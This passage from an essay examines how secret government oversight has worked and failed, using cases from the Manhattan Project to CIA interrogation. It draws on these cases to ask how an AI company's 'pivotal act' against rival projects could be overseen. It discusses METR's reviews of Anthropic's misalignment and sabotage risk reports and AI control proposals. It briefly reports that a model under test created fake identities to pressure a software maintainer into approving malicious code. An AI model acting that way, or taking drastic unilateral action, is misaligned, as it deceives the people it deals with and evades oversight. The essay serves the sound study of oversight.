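The Gang of Eight dates from 1980. President Carter had not told either intelligence committee about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran until after it failed. Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The sponsors of the new law expected the eight leaders to decide when to inform the full committees. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the committees' published rules never seem to have covered this, and any procedures that existed came from the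 executive branch.

Congress tightened the law in 2010. When a president now restricts a finding to the eight leaders, every other committee member must be told that it exists and given a general description. Within 180 days, the president must also either show those members the finding or give the eight leaders written reasons for continuing to withhold it. In Pozen's terms, the first rule turns a deep secret into a shallow one for about thirty more legislators. That rule would be a useful model for AI, since members who know a secret exists can at least press their leaders about it.

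### Paying for the atomic bomb

Congress funded the Manhattan Project, though most members did not know what the money was for. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought that members of Congress had no right to its secrets merely because of their office. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, this policy worked while the project could draw on money that Congress had already voted for the army's engineers. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year, and President Roosevelt agreed that a few congressional leaders would have to know.

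On 18 February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, went with the scientist Vannevar Bush and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, to brief the leaders of the House on the atomic bomb project. They met the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin, and explained the project's history and cost, the bomb's likely power and how it might help win the war. In June Stimson and Bush gave the same briefing to four senators. These were the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee that handled the army's budget, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

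All seven legislators promised to help, and none is known to have leaked the secret. The House leaders said they would handle the appropriation in committee so that nobody would discover its purpose. Bush found the meeting "most reassuring". The seven had become the partners the project's managers needed, but nobody was left to ask on the public's behalf whether the bomb was a good idea.

Senator Harry Truman seemed better placed to investigate because his committee had its own staff and a national reputation for exposing waste in war production. In June 1943 it began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building the Hanford plutonium works. As the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* recounts, Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for what happened there.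 The committee later decided to visit anyway, but the War Department refused to allow it.

The Department of Energy dates Truman's knowledge of the Manhattan Project to April 1945, when he became president, but he had picked up a rumour before that. He had dropped his inquiry on one official's word, yet in July 1943 he put part of the secret in an ordinary letter, telling a former Senate colleague that the land was for a plant to make a secret weapon with a terrific explosion.

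By February 1945 the project had spent $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people. Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) recounts how he asked a House subcommittee for permission to move more money into it. He told the members that the project was extremely secret, ordered by the president and vital to winning the war. He declined to answer several of their questions, and nobody objected.

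Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to satisfy. He had heard stories of waste and threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson, the War Department's second-ranking civilian, told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project, but he vouched for it by naming the scientists and companies involved. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he expected would satisfy the congressman "for the time being". In May Engel and four other congressmen toured the uranium plants in Tennessee. They could judge whether the army was overpaying for houses, but not whether it should build the bomb.

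The legislators were understandably sympathetic, since the country was at war and feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Overseers of a pivotal act would hear a similar argument about the threat of human extinction.

### What the CIA's overseers knew

The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of CIA interrogation produced the most detailed account of how confidential oversight can fail. Its staff studied more than six million pages of CIA records, and the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA had held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used harsh methods on at least 39 of them, including waterboarding, which simulates drowning.

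The CIA first described these methods to the committee's leaders in September 2002, the month after interrogators used them on a prisoner. The chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information and did not get it. Most of the committee's members heard about the methods on 6 September 2006, the day President Bush told the public about the prisons. By then, 117 of the 119 prisoners had entered CIA custody.

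The information the overseers did receive was unreliable. The committee examined twenty of the CIA's most prominent claims that the harsh methods had produced valuable intelligence, and concluded that every one was wrong in some fundamental respect. The CIA admitted to mistakes but denied that it had systematically misled Congress. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the report, complaining that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved. These criticisms bear more on whether the interrogations worked than on the timing of the briefings, which the committee reconstructed from the CIA's own records.

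If officials can choose how to classify their own activities, they can to some extent choose who oversees them. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) noted that Dennis Blair, then the director of national intelligence, said the programme had not been a covert action, so the limited notice meant for covert actions should not have applied. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, had given a conflicting account. Officials had also adopted an informal "Gang of Four", which included only the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees. The Federation's *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that the Bush administration first disclosed its warrantless surveillance programme to this smaller group.

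Private objections had little effect. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to the CIA in February 2003 advising it not to destroy its videotapes of interrogations. The CIA destroyed them in 2005, and the Senate committee began its own inquiry only after the press reported their destruction in 2007. The committee's staff had to read the documents in a CIA building, on computers the agency provided. CIA employees searched some of those computers, and the agency's director eventually apologised.

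Late notice is an older problem. The law lets a president withhold advance notice and inform the committees afterwards in a "timely fashion". In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and instructed the CIA's director not to tell Congress, which learned of them that November after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. In June 2025 the Trump administration told Republican leaders before American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees said they had received no advance briefing. The covert action law did not apply to that raid because it was an acknowledged military operation. But the raid was a preventive attack, and a pivotal act would probably be one too.

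### Overseers with nobody to consult

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few legislators who knew about the warrantless surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney with his concerns. He wrote by hand because he could not show the letter to a typist. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he could not consult staff or counsel. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope to prove that he had objected. The public found out about the programme from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

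According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of the Gang of Eight object that its members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues. Without notes, it can be impossible to establish later what anyone agreed to. Nancy Pelosi attended a CIA briefing on interrogation in September 2002 as the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. In 2009 she said officials had told her at the briefing that they were not waterboarding anyone. According to the CIA's records, they had described the methods already in use.

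Supporters of limited briefings reply that the leaders can take concerns straight to the president and use the budget to block a programme. These are real advantages, since the eight include some of the most powerful people in Congress. But they would have to persuade colleagues to cut off money for a programme they could not describe. The full committees have more help, with a few dozen staff each, but they oversee eighteen agencies that spend roughly $100 billion a year.

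Members do have the drastic option of revealing a secret in Congress, where the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say. This protection allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing in 1971. Both chambers also have procedures for publishing secrets over a president's objection, though neither has ever completed one. Disclosure is a clumsy way to object to most programmes, but a pivotal act depends on surprise, so a single member could probably stop it with a speech. Planners would know this and would want to confide only in people who already agreed with them.

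### A court that hears one side

Unlike the committees, the surveillance court can in most cases stop the government from going ahead. From 1979 to 2012 it approved nearly 34,000 applications and rejected 11, a record that critics call a rubber stamp. But the approval rate understates the court's influence. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, reported that the government had substantially changed about 24% of the applications submitted in three months of 2013 after questions from the court.

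In December 2019, Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported on a more basic weakness. He found 17 significant errors or omissions in four successive applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The FBI had left out evidence that weakened its case, including that Page had told the CIA about his contacts with Russians. An FBI lawyer had altered an email in a way that concealed this relationship. A different judge approved each application, and the Justice Department later conceded that at least two of the applications had been invalid.

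Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation. In 2020 his staff checked a sample of 29 other applications and found apparent errors in all 25 for which the FBI could produce its supporting files, though the department judged nearly all of the errors minor.

The judges could refuse the wiretap applications, but they knew only what the FBI told them, and nobody represented Page. Since 2015 the court has been able to call on outside lawyers when a case raises a new or significant legal question, but those lawyers would not ordinarily have had the FBI's files. Horowitz found the errors because his staff could read more than a million documents and question more than 100 witnesses. However, he had no power to refuse an application, and he began his review after the wiretaps had ended. An overseer of a pivotal act would need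 both Horowitz's access to evidence and the judges' power to refuse.

### Objections that worked

Secret oversight has sometimes changed a secret programme. From 2006 the surveillance court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, on condition that analysts searched them only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing new records with a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met that standard. In March Reggie Walton, a judge on the court, forbade any search that the court had not approved in advance, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. The restriction lasted about six months, until the NSA persuaded him that it had fixed the problems.

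The public knew nothing about this until 2013, so a confidential forum can impose real consequences without publicity. But the violations had gone on for more than two years, and the court learned of them only because the government reported them. The NSA could also correct its searches and carry on, whereas mistakes in a pivotal act could not be corrected afterward.

Congressional leaders have had some success too. In 2004 the Bush administration planned covert support for its preferred candidates in Iraq's first election after the invasion. Pelosi, by then the Democratic leader in the House and one of the eight, objected strongly to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice. According to press accounts, the White House then scaled back or dropped the plan. Pelosi had heard about it in time, and she could see without a technical staff why it was wrong to interfere secretly in an election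 meant to establish a democracy. The administration also had reason to care about her opinion because it needed Congress for other things.

An AI company might have no such reason to care what a legislator thought. And even experts struggle to answer the main question about its plan, which is whether its AI would do what the developers intended.

### Overseeing an AI company

Two proposals from 2025 would let outsiders see inside AI companies, although neither is specifically about pivotal acts. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, addresses the danger that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. The planners of a pivotal act would also be a few people with exclusive access to a very powerful AI. They would reject the comparison, but outsiders might not be able to tell a pivotal act from a coup until it was too late.

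Forethought would prefer companies to publish what their AI systems can do, who is using them and for what, and which rules they are trained to follow. Where publication would endanger national security or help criminals, it wants the information to go to four groups:

- a significant number of the project's employees
- officials in the executive branch
- legislators, including several from each major party
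- expert bodies, such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors

The auditors would have deep enough access to check that the information is accurate and that any redactions are justified. Legislators would then not have to rely, as Patterson's subcommittee did, on a company's word about what it had left out. Including all major parties would prevent an administration from informing only its allies. Forethought also recommends sharing access to powerful AI itself. Otherwise, overseers might have to assess a superhuman planner's work without comparable help.

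Hundreds of people might receive this information, which could threaten operational secrecy, but most of them could learn what Forethought wants them to know about an AI's capabilities and uses without learning the date or target of a particular operation. Enforcement is the greater difficulty. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It also warns that if one project gets far ahead, nobody else may know enough to audit it, and the AI systems that help with the audit might be secretly loyal to somebody.

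The second proposal comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI systems deceive their developers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on AI that a company uses only internally, since rules on AI have mostly covered products released to the public. It recommends that each company set up an internal team and an independent board. The team would test a new system and write a report. The board would then decide whether the company may use the system and, if so, which employees could use it and for what purposes.

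This board would not have to wait for a briefing, because it could review records of how people were using the AI, run regular audits of who had access, and commission outside assessments. Automatic alarms could flag unusual activity and lock out users who broke the rules. The board could also pass information to a government agency, which might be able to veto a decision in high-stakes cases.

Continuous access to the records would be a major improvement on what the Gang of Eight receives, but the board could still have trouble spotting a pivotal act if its planners had divided it into bounded tasks. The board would have to notice that a factory design, a set of network maps and a study of foreign chip supplies were parts of one plan, and a company could do some of that work where the board had no access.

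Stix and colleagues suggest that the board could be outside experts appointed by the company, or officials from a government agency. They concede that an external board may fail if the company can overrule or disband it. A company planning a pivotal act would also be unlikely to appoint people who might forbid it. Government officials would be harder to dismiss, but they might want the act to go ahead too.

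### Officials in a hurry

The American think tank RAND has been running exercises on how the US government might respond to AGI. Rich Girven describes them as two-hour tabletop games. Each group of participants advises the president during a crisis, with someone playing the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

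Participants who thought that AGI would give the first country to reach it a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required "short-circuiting the U.S. government's traditional processes". Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing.

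A two-hour game is weak evidence of what officials would do in a real crisis, and oversight is only one of the processes they might skip. But the result fits the wartime record, in which legislators approved money without getting answers because they believed the country had no time to lose. That belief also makes a decisive intervention attractive and makes review look like a dangerous delay. If officials wait until the crisis to design an oversight body, the people with the most influence over its design may be those who want to avoid oversight.

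Predd and colleagues also found that participants had to judge whether technical claims were true, including the company's claim to have reached AGI, and wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. An oversight body would need the same ability, because otherwise its members would be relying on a company that was asking for their help.

### What powers would a body need?

A body overseeing a decisive plan would need authority from a law passed in advance, and that law would have to cover companies as well as the government. The body would also need a publicly debated rule of the kind that second-order publicity requires, because eight people cannot consent on behalf of a public that has never considered the question.

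Planners should have to inform the oversight body as soon as they start preparing a plan. By the time the AI is available and a rival is close behind, its members will feel the same pressure as the planners.

The members would need to see original records, question employees without a manager present and inspect the AI systems, with penalties for anyone who misled them. They would also need lawyers, and technical experts under the same secrecy rules. Someone on the staff should have the job of arguing against the plan, since nobody did this for Carter Page. The planners should have no say in choosing the members, and at least some members should be known to doubt that such an act is ever justified.

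The body's refusal would have to stop the intervention, which the power to cut next year's budget can't do. The intervention should therefore require the body's explicit approval, and silence should count as a refusal. Stix and colleagues mention the controls on nuclear weapons, which require two people to act together, as a model for restricting access to powerful AI. A similar control could prevent an AI from working on the final steps until several members of the body approved. A determined company might get around this control, but it would have to do so knowingly, and its engineers might refuse to help.

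The planners' best objection is that a slow or timid body could block the only act that would prevent a catastrophe. Members might be too cautious because they will share the blame if they approve a disaster, while hardly anyone may ever know if they wrongly refuse. The body could avoid unnecessary delay by studying the plan in advance and keeping enough members on call to decide within hours. The surveillance court already has a judge on duty at all times. No procedure can remove the risk of a wrong refusal, however, and refusing to accept that risk means accepting planners who answer to nobody.

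Members who disagreed with the majority would need a lawful way to continue the argument, which would give them less reason to leak to the press. They could appeal to a panel of judges with the same clearance, and they could put their reasons in writing for eventual publication. Whistleblowers would still need protection in case the planners never told the body about an intervention.

Each additional member also brings some risk of a leak. How much depends on how many people already know and how discreet the newcomers are. Suppose that each insider has a 0.1% chance of leaking the plan in a year, and that the body adds 20 people, including staff. The numbers are invented:

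| People who already know | Each newcomer's chance of leaking in a year | Chance of a leak before the body knows | Chance of a leak afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 6 | 1% | 0.6% | 19% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% | 27% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% | 39% |

Oversight adds little risk to a project that already involves hundreds of people, provided the people it brings in are as discreet as the insiders. It adds more risk to a group of six. Suppose one plan in six is harmful and the body would stop half of those. It would then prevent a harmful act about 8% of the time. Leaks by newcomers as discreet as the six would spoil a good plan less than 2% of the time. If the newcomers were ten times as likely to leak, that figure would rise to about 15%, and the six would have some reason to refuse oversight. This comparison leaves out good plans that the body wrongly rejects and attacks that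 leaks provoke.

The chance of a leak depends on how long people know the plan as well as how many know it. If the 20 less discreet newcomers knew it for only a month, the chance of a leak over the year would be about 2%, compared with 19% if they knew it all year. But late notice was one of the main reasons that oversight of CIA interrogation failed. The planners can get around this by giving the body different facts at different times. Members could spend a year studying the general plan, the AI's abilities and the kinds of target. The planners could hold back the date and exact locations until the last few days, because members would not need them to judge whether the act is right.

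## Can classified review show that a plan is sound?

An oversight body would rely on classified review to check what the planners told it. In such a review, outside experts examine a secret plan or system and promise not to reveal what they learn. They might have to judge whether the AI behaves as its developers claim, whether the plan would work, and whether anyone should carry it out. Tests and calculations can help with the first two questions. Experts can only advise on the third, because going ahead would impose risks on other people and expertise gives nobody the right to do that.

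Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers put the chance that the AI behaves as claimed at 80%, and the chance that the operation then succeeds at 70%. The plan would have a 56% chance of success. If success would remove the danger of an AI catastrophe and half of all failures would cause one, going ahead would carry a 22% risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk of doing nothing at 30% will favour the plan, and someone who puts it at 10% will oppose it, though both accept everything the reviewers found. Two people who agreed on every number could still disagree about whether a company should be allowed to disable other countries' computers.

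### The Franck Report and the scientific panel

The Manhattan Project's physicists had good reason to conclude that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1945 the government asked some of them how to use the bomb, which was a different kind of question.

That May, Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientific administrators, to advise President Truman on atomic policy. Its scientific panel consisted of the physicists Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. They were experts on the bomb but knew very little about the state of Japan. On 1 June, the day after meeting the panel, the committee recommended dropping the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, and suggested a war plant surrounded by workers' houses as the target.

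Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, who had done much of the early work on plutonium, were worried about what would happen after the war. Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report on 11 June. They argued that Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years, whereas General Groves thought it might take twenty. They also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust the United States would need for an international agreement on controlling the bomb. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

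Franck and Compton took the dissenters' report to Washington the next day and left it with an aide because Stimson was unavailable. Compton, one of the government's official reviewers, attached a cover letter objecting that the report did not mention the lives that using the bomb might save.

The committee's staff then asked the scientific panel whether a demonstration might end the war. The panel replied on 16 June that it could not propose one likely to do so and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It reported that other scientists on the project disagreed. In the same memorandum, the four physicists said they had no "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power raised.

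The panel's physicists could judge whether a test explosion would look impressive, but whether it would make Japan surrender depended on Japanese politics, which they had no way to assess. "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan," Oppenheimer said in 1954, adding that they hadn't known whether an invasion was inevitable. The panel had answered a policy question with evidence about physics, and Stimson quoted its answer when he defended the bombing in a 1947 magazine article.

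The panel did change one thing by advising the United States to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. The Interim Committee had earlier opposed telling the Soviets, but on 21 June it recommended that Truman mention the weapon to them at the coming Allied conference. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, which Stalin already knew from his spies.

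The Franck Report changed nothing before the bombing, and there is no good evidence that Truman saw it. It correctly forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have its own bomb, which was first tested four years later. Nobody can say whether the demonstration it proposed would have worked. But the scientists who wrote it were insiders with clearances, and they submitted their written objection through the proper channel eight weeks before Hiroshima. They had no right to a hearing or a reply, so the government could ignore them without explaining why.

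### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Edward Teller and others urged a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, consulted its General Advisory Committee. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and the other members included Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi.

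Eight of the nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. They had much better information than the panel of 1945. They could see the commission's secret weapons research and heard from General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the diplomat George Kennan.

They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They noted that it would need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and that reactor capacity used to make tritium could not also make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. All eight advised against a crash programme, mainly because the bomb's power had no evident limit and its most likely use was to destroy whole cities. Six of them wrote that the United States should never build it. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to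 renounce it. They thought existing methods could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

The commissioners themselves split three to two against a crash programme. The Joint Chiefs and influential members of Congress wanted the bomb, and Truman appointed three senior officials to advise him. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Soviets could build one, they said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

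The technical advice was broadly sound but wrong about the design. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that the design under discussion probably would not work. Ulam and Teller found a better one the following year, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Oppenheimer later called the new design "technically sweet" and described the 1949 proposal as a tortured thing that made little technical sense. His opposition softened once the design improved, which suggests that his moral argument had rested partly on doubts about feasibility. A reviewer who thinks a plan is both unworkable and wrong should keep the two objections separate, because someone may later make the plan workable.

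The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the pledge Fermi and Rabi wanted would have failed for reasons no physicist could have found in the commission's files.

Truman was entitled to overrule the committee, since he was the elected president and had heard its advice. Oppenheimer's treatment is more worrying for anyone designing a review, because experts who expect the same have a reason to tell planners what they want to hear. In 1954 the commission revoked his security clearance after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

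### METR's access to Anthropic

The closest current equivalent in AI is the work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models and reviews companies' safety claims. AI companies showed it more and more unpublished material during 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, and saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents at work inside companies.

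These reviewers also criticized what they read. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not establish it. For example, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence about the model persuaded it. Planners of a pivotal act could likewise be right about their AI for bad reasons, and they would need someone to tell them before they relied on the same reasoning again.

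The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

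A larger investigation followed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether the company was developing AI faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself. They interviewed about fifteen employees. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what else it could see:

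- test scores for unreleased models
- records of computing power and of how efficiently the company used it
- staff numbers, surveys and the volume of computer code that employees and AI agents produced
- internal documents on research that AI had done by itself

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information as too sensitive even for METR.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published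 the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July had been low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on its expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones.

### What the public could not check

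METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered measures of progress inside the training process, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out and say which conclusions depended on them.

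Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could serve as a road map for competitors, which would make the risks worse. That is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, similar to the argument for hiding a pivotal act's methods. But a company about to sell shares to the public also had a financial motive for the redactions, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

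The review exposed at least one gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public Risk Report in August that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and said that more than 2 seemed plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version could easily have imagined something much smaller. Nobody outside the company could have pointed out the gap without seeing both versions.

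The arrangement still depends heavily on trust. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR accepted no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts such arrangements with the independence expected of bank examiners, since AI companies decide which reviewers to let in.

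Anthropic has since accepted stricter terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Its alternative is to let outsiders see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Evaluators with the lowest level of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

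The right to object publicly to a redaction is worth copying, because it turns a deep secret into a shallow one, where the public knows that something is being withheld but not what it is. It would work less well for a pivotal act. METR can publish its conclusion that research is speeding up, but experts who announced that a plan to disable rival projects was likely to work would alert those rivals to it. The experts would have to report their conclusions only to the oversight body, which would then be the only check on them.

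The METR reviews examined models, the pace of research and the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports, but none examined a decisive plan. The claims listed in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The listed claim closest to human intentions concerns "deliberately engineered misalignment", meaning what somebody might build into a model. A company could pass such a review while planning to use a perfectly obedient model against its competitors.

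Even the claims about models are hard to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could clearly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it.

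Outsiders can also demand more evidence than a company offers. thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Legislators would then see the evidence without revealing it to competitors, although few legislators could interpret it without METR's help.

### Government testers and compulsory audits

Governments test some models too. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear warheads, has tested Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons in a classified setting. Its experts can recognise a dangerous answer that Anthropic's staff have no clearance to judge. Each side has secrets, and the testers can tell the company that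 an answer is dangerous without explaining exactly why.

Testing a powerful AI is itself risky. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Reviewers of a pivotal act might want to see the AI attempt part of the operation, but they would have to be very sure that the test would not affect anything outside it.

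Outside review is slowly becoming mandatory. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits start in 2028, so a plan set for 2027 could be completed before the first one.

The European Commission already has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, itself or through independent experts, and can demand access to source code. It can restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These penalties give the Commission leverage over companies that want European customers, but the threat of a fine would do little to deter a group that thought it was about to save the world.

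The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover a plan that a government had adopted. It has exemptions for research before a product reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how far these protect companies' internal work. That disagreement matters because a pivotal act would probably use a model that nobody had put on sale.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

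All these reviewers learn the secrets and have to keep them. With a zero-knowledge proof, a technique from computer science, a reviewer could confirm that a claim is true and learn nothing else, which would remove most of the risk of a leak.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston adapted the idea to nuclear weapons in *A Zero-knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead, but the host, who owns it, won't let anyone see the design. The three researchers propose firing neutrons through the object into a bank of detectors behind it. Dense or thick parts block more neutrons, so the raw counts would form a crude picture of the inside. To hide that picture, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with enough counts to bring the total for a genuine warhead up to an agreed number.

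In this invented example there are three detectors and the agreed total is 1,000:

| Detector | Secret preload | Neutrons through a genuine warhead | Total | Neutrons through a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| C | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine warhead they are all about 1,000, as the inspector already expected, so the inspector learns nothing from them about the design. Neutron counts vary at random, typically by about √1,000, or 32. The fake's reading of 1,200 at detector B is 200 above the agreed number, more than six times the typical variation, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The preloads also vary at random, in a way that gives each total the same scatter, so the inspector can't learn anything from the noise either.

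A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit the fake, with 200 at detector B instead of 400. The inspector therefore also tests a warhead known to be genuine, and tosses a coin to decide which set of detectors goes with which object. If the host has prepared one set for the genuine warhead and one for the fake, the coin toss has a 50% chance of swapping them and exposing the trick. Over ten rounds with fresh detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection every time is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

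The inspector still needs one warhead that is certainly genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest choosing it at random from missiles in service, because a country would be foolish to arm its missiles with fakes. Comparing neutron counts shows only that two objects match, so confidence that they are real warheads depends on where the inspector got the first one. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the comparison in a laboratory, using arrangements of metal cubes instead of weapons.

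### Sealed computers and automated inspectors

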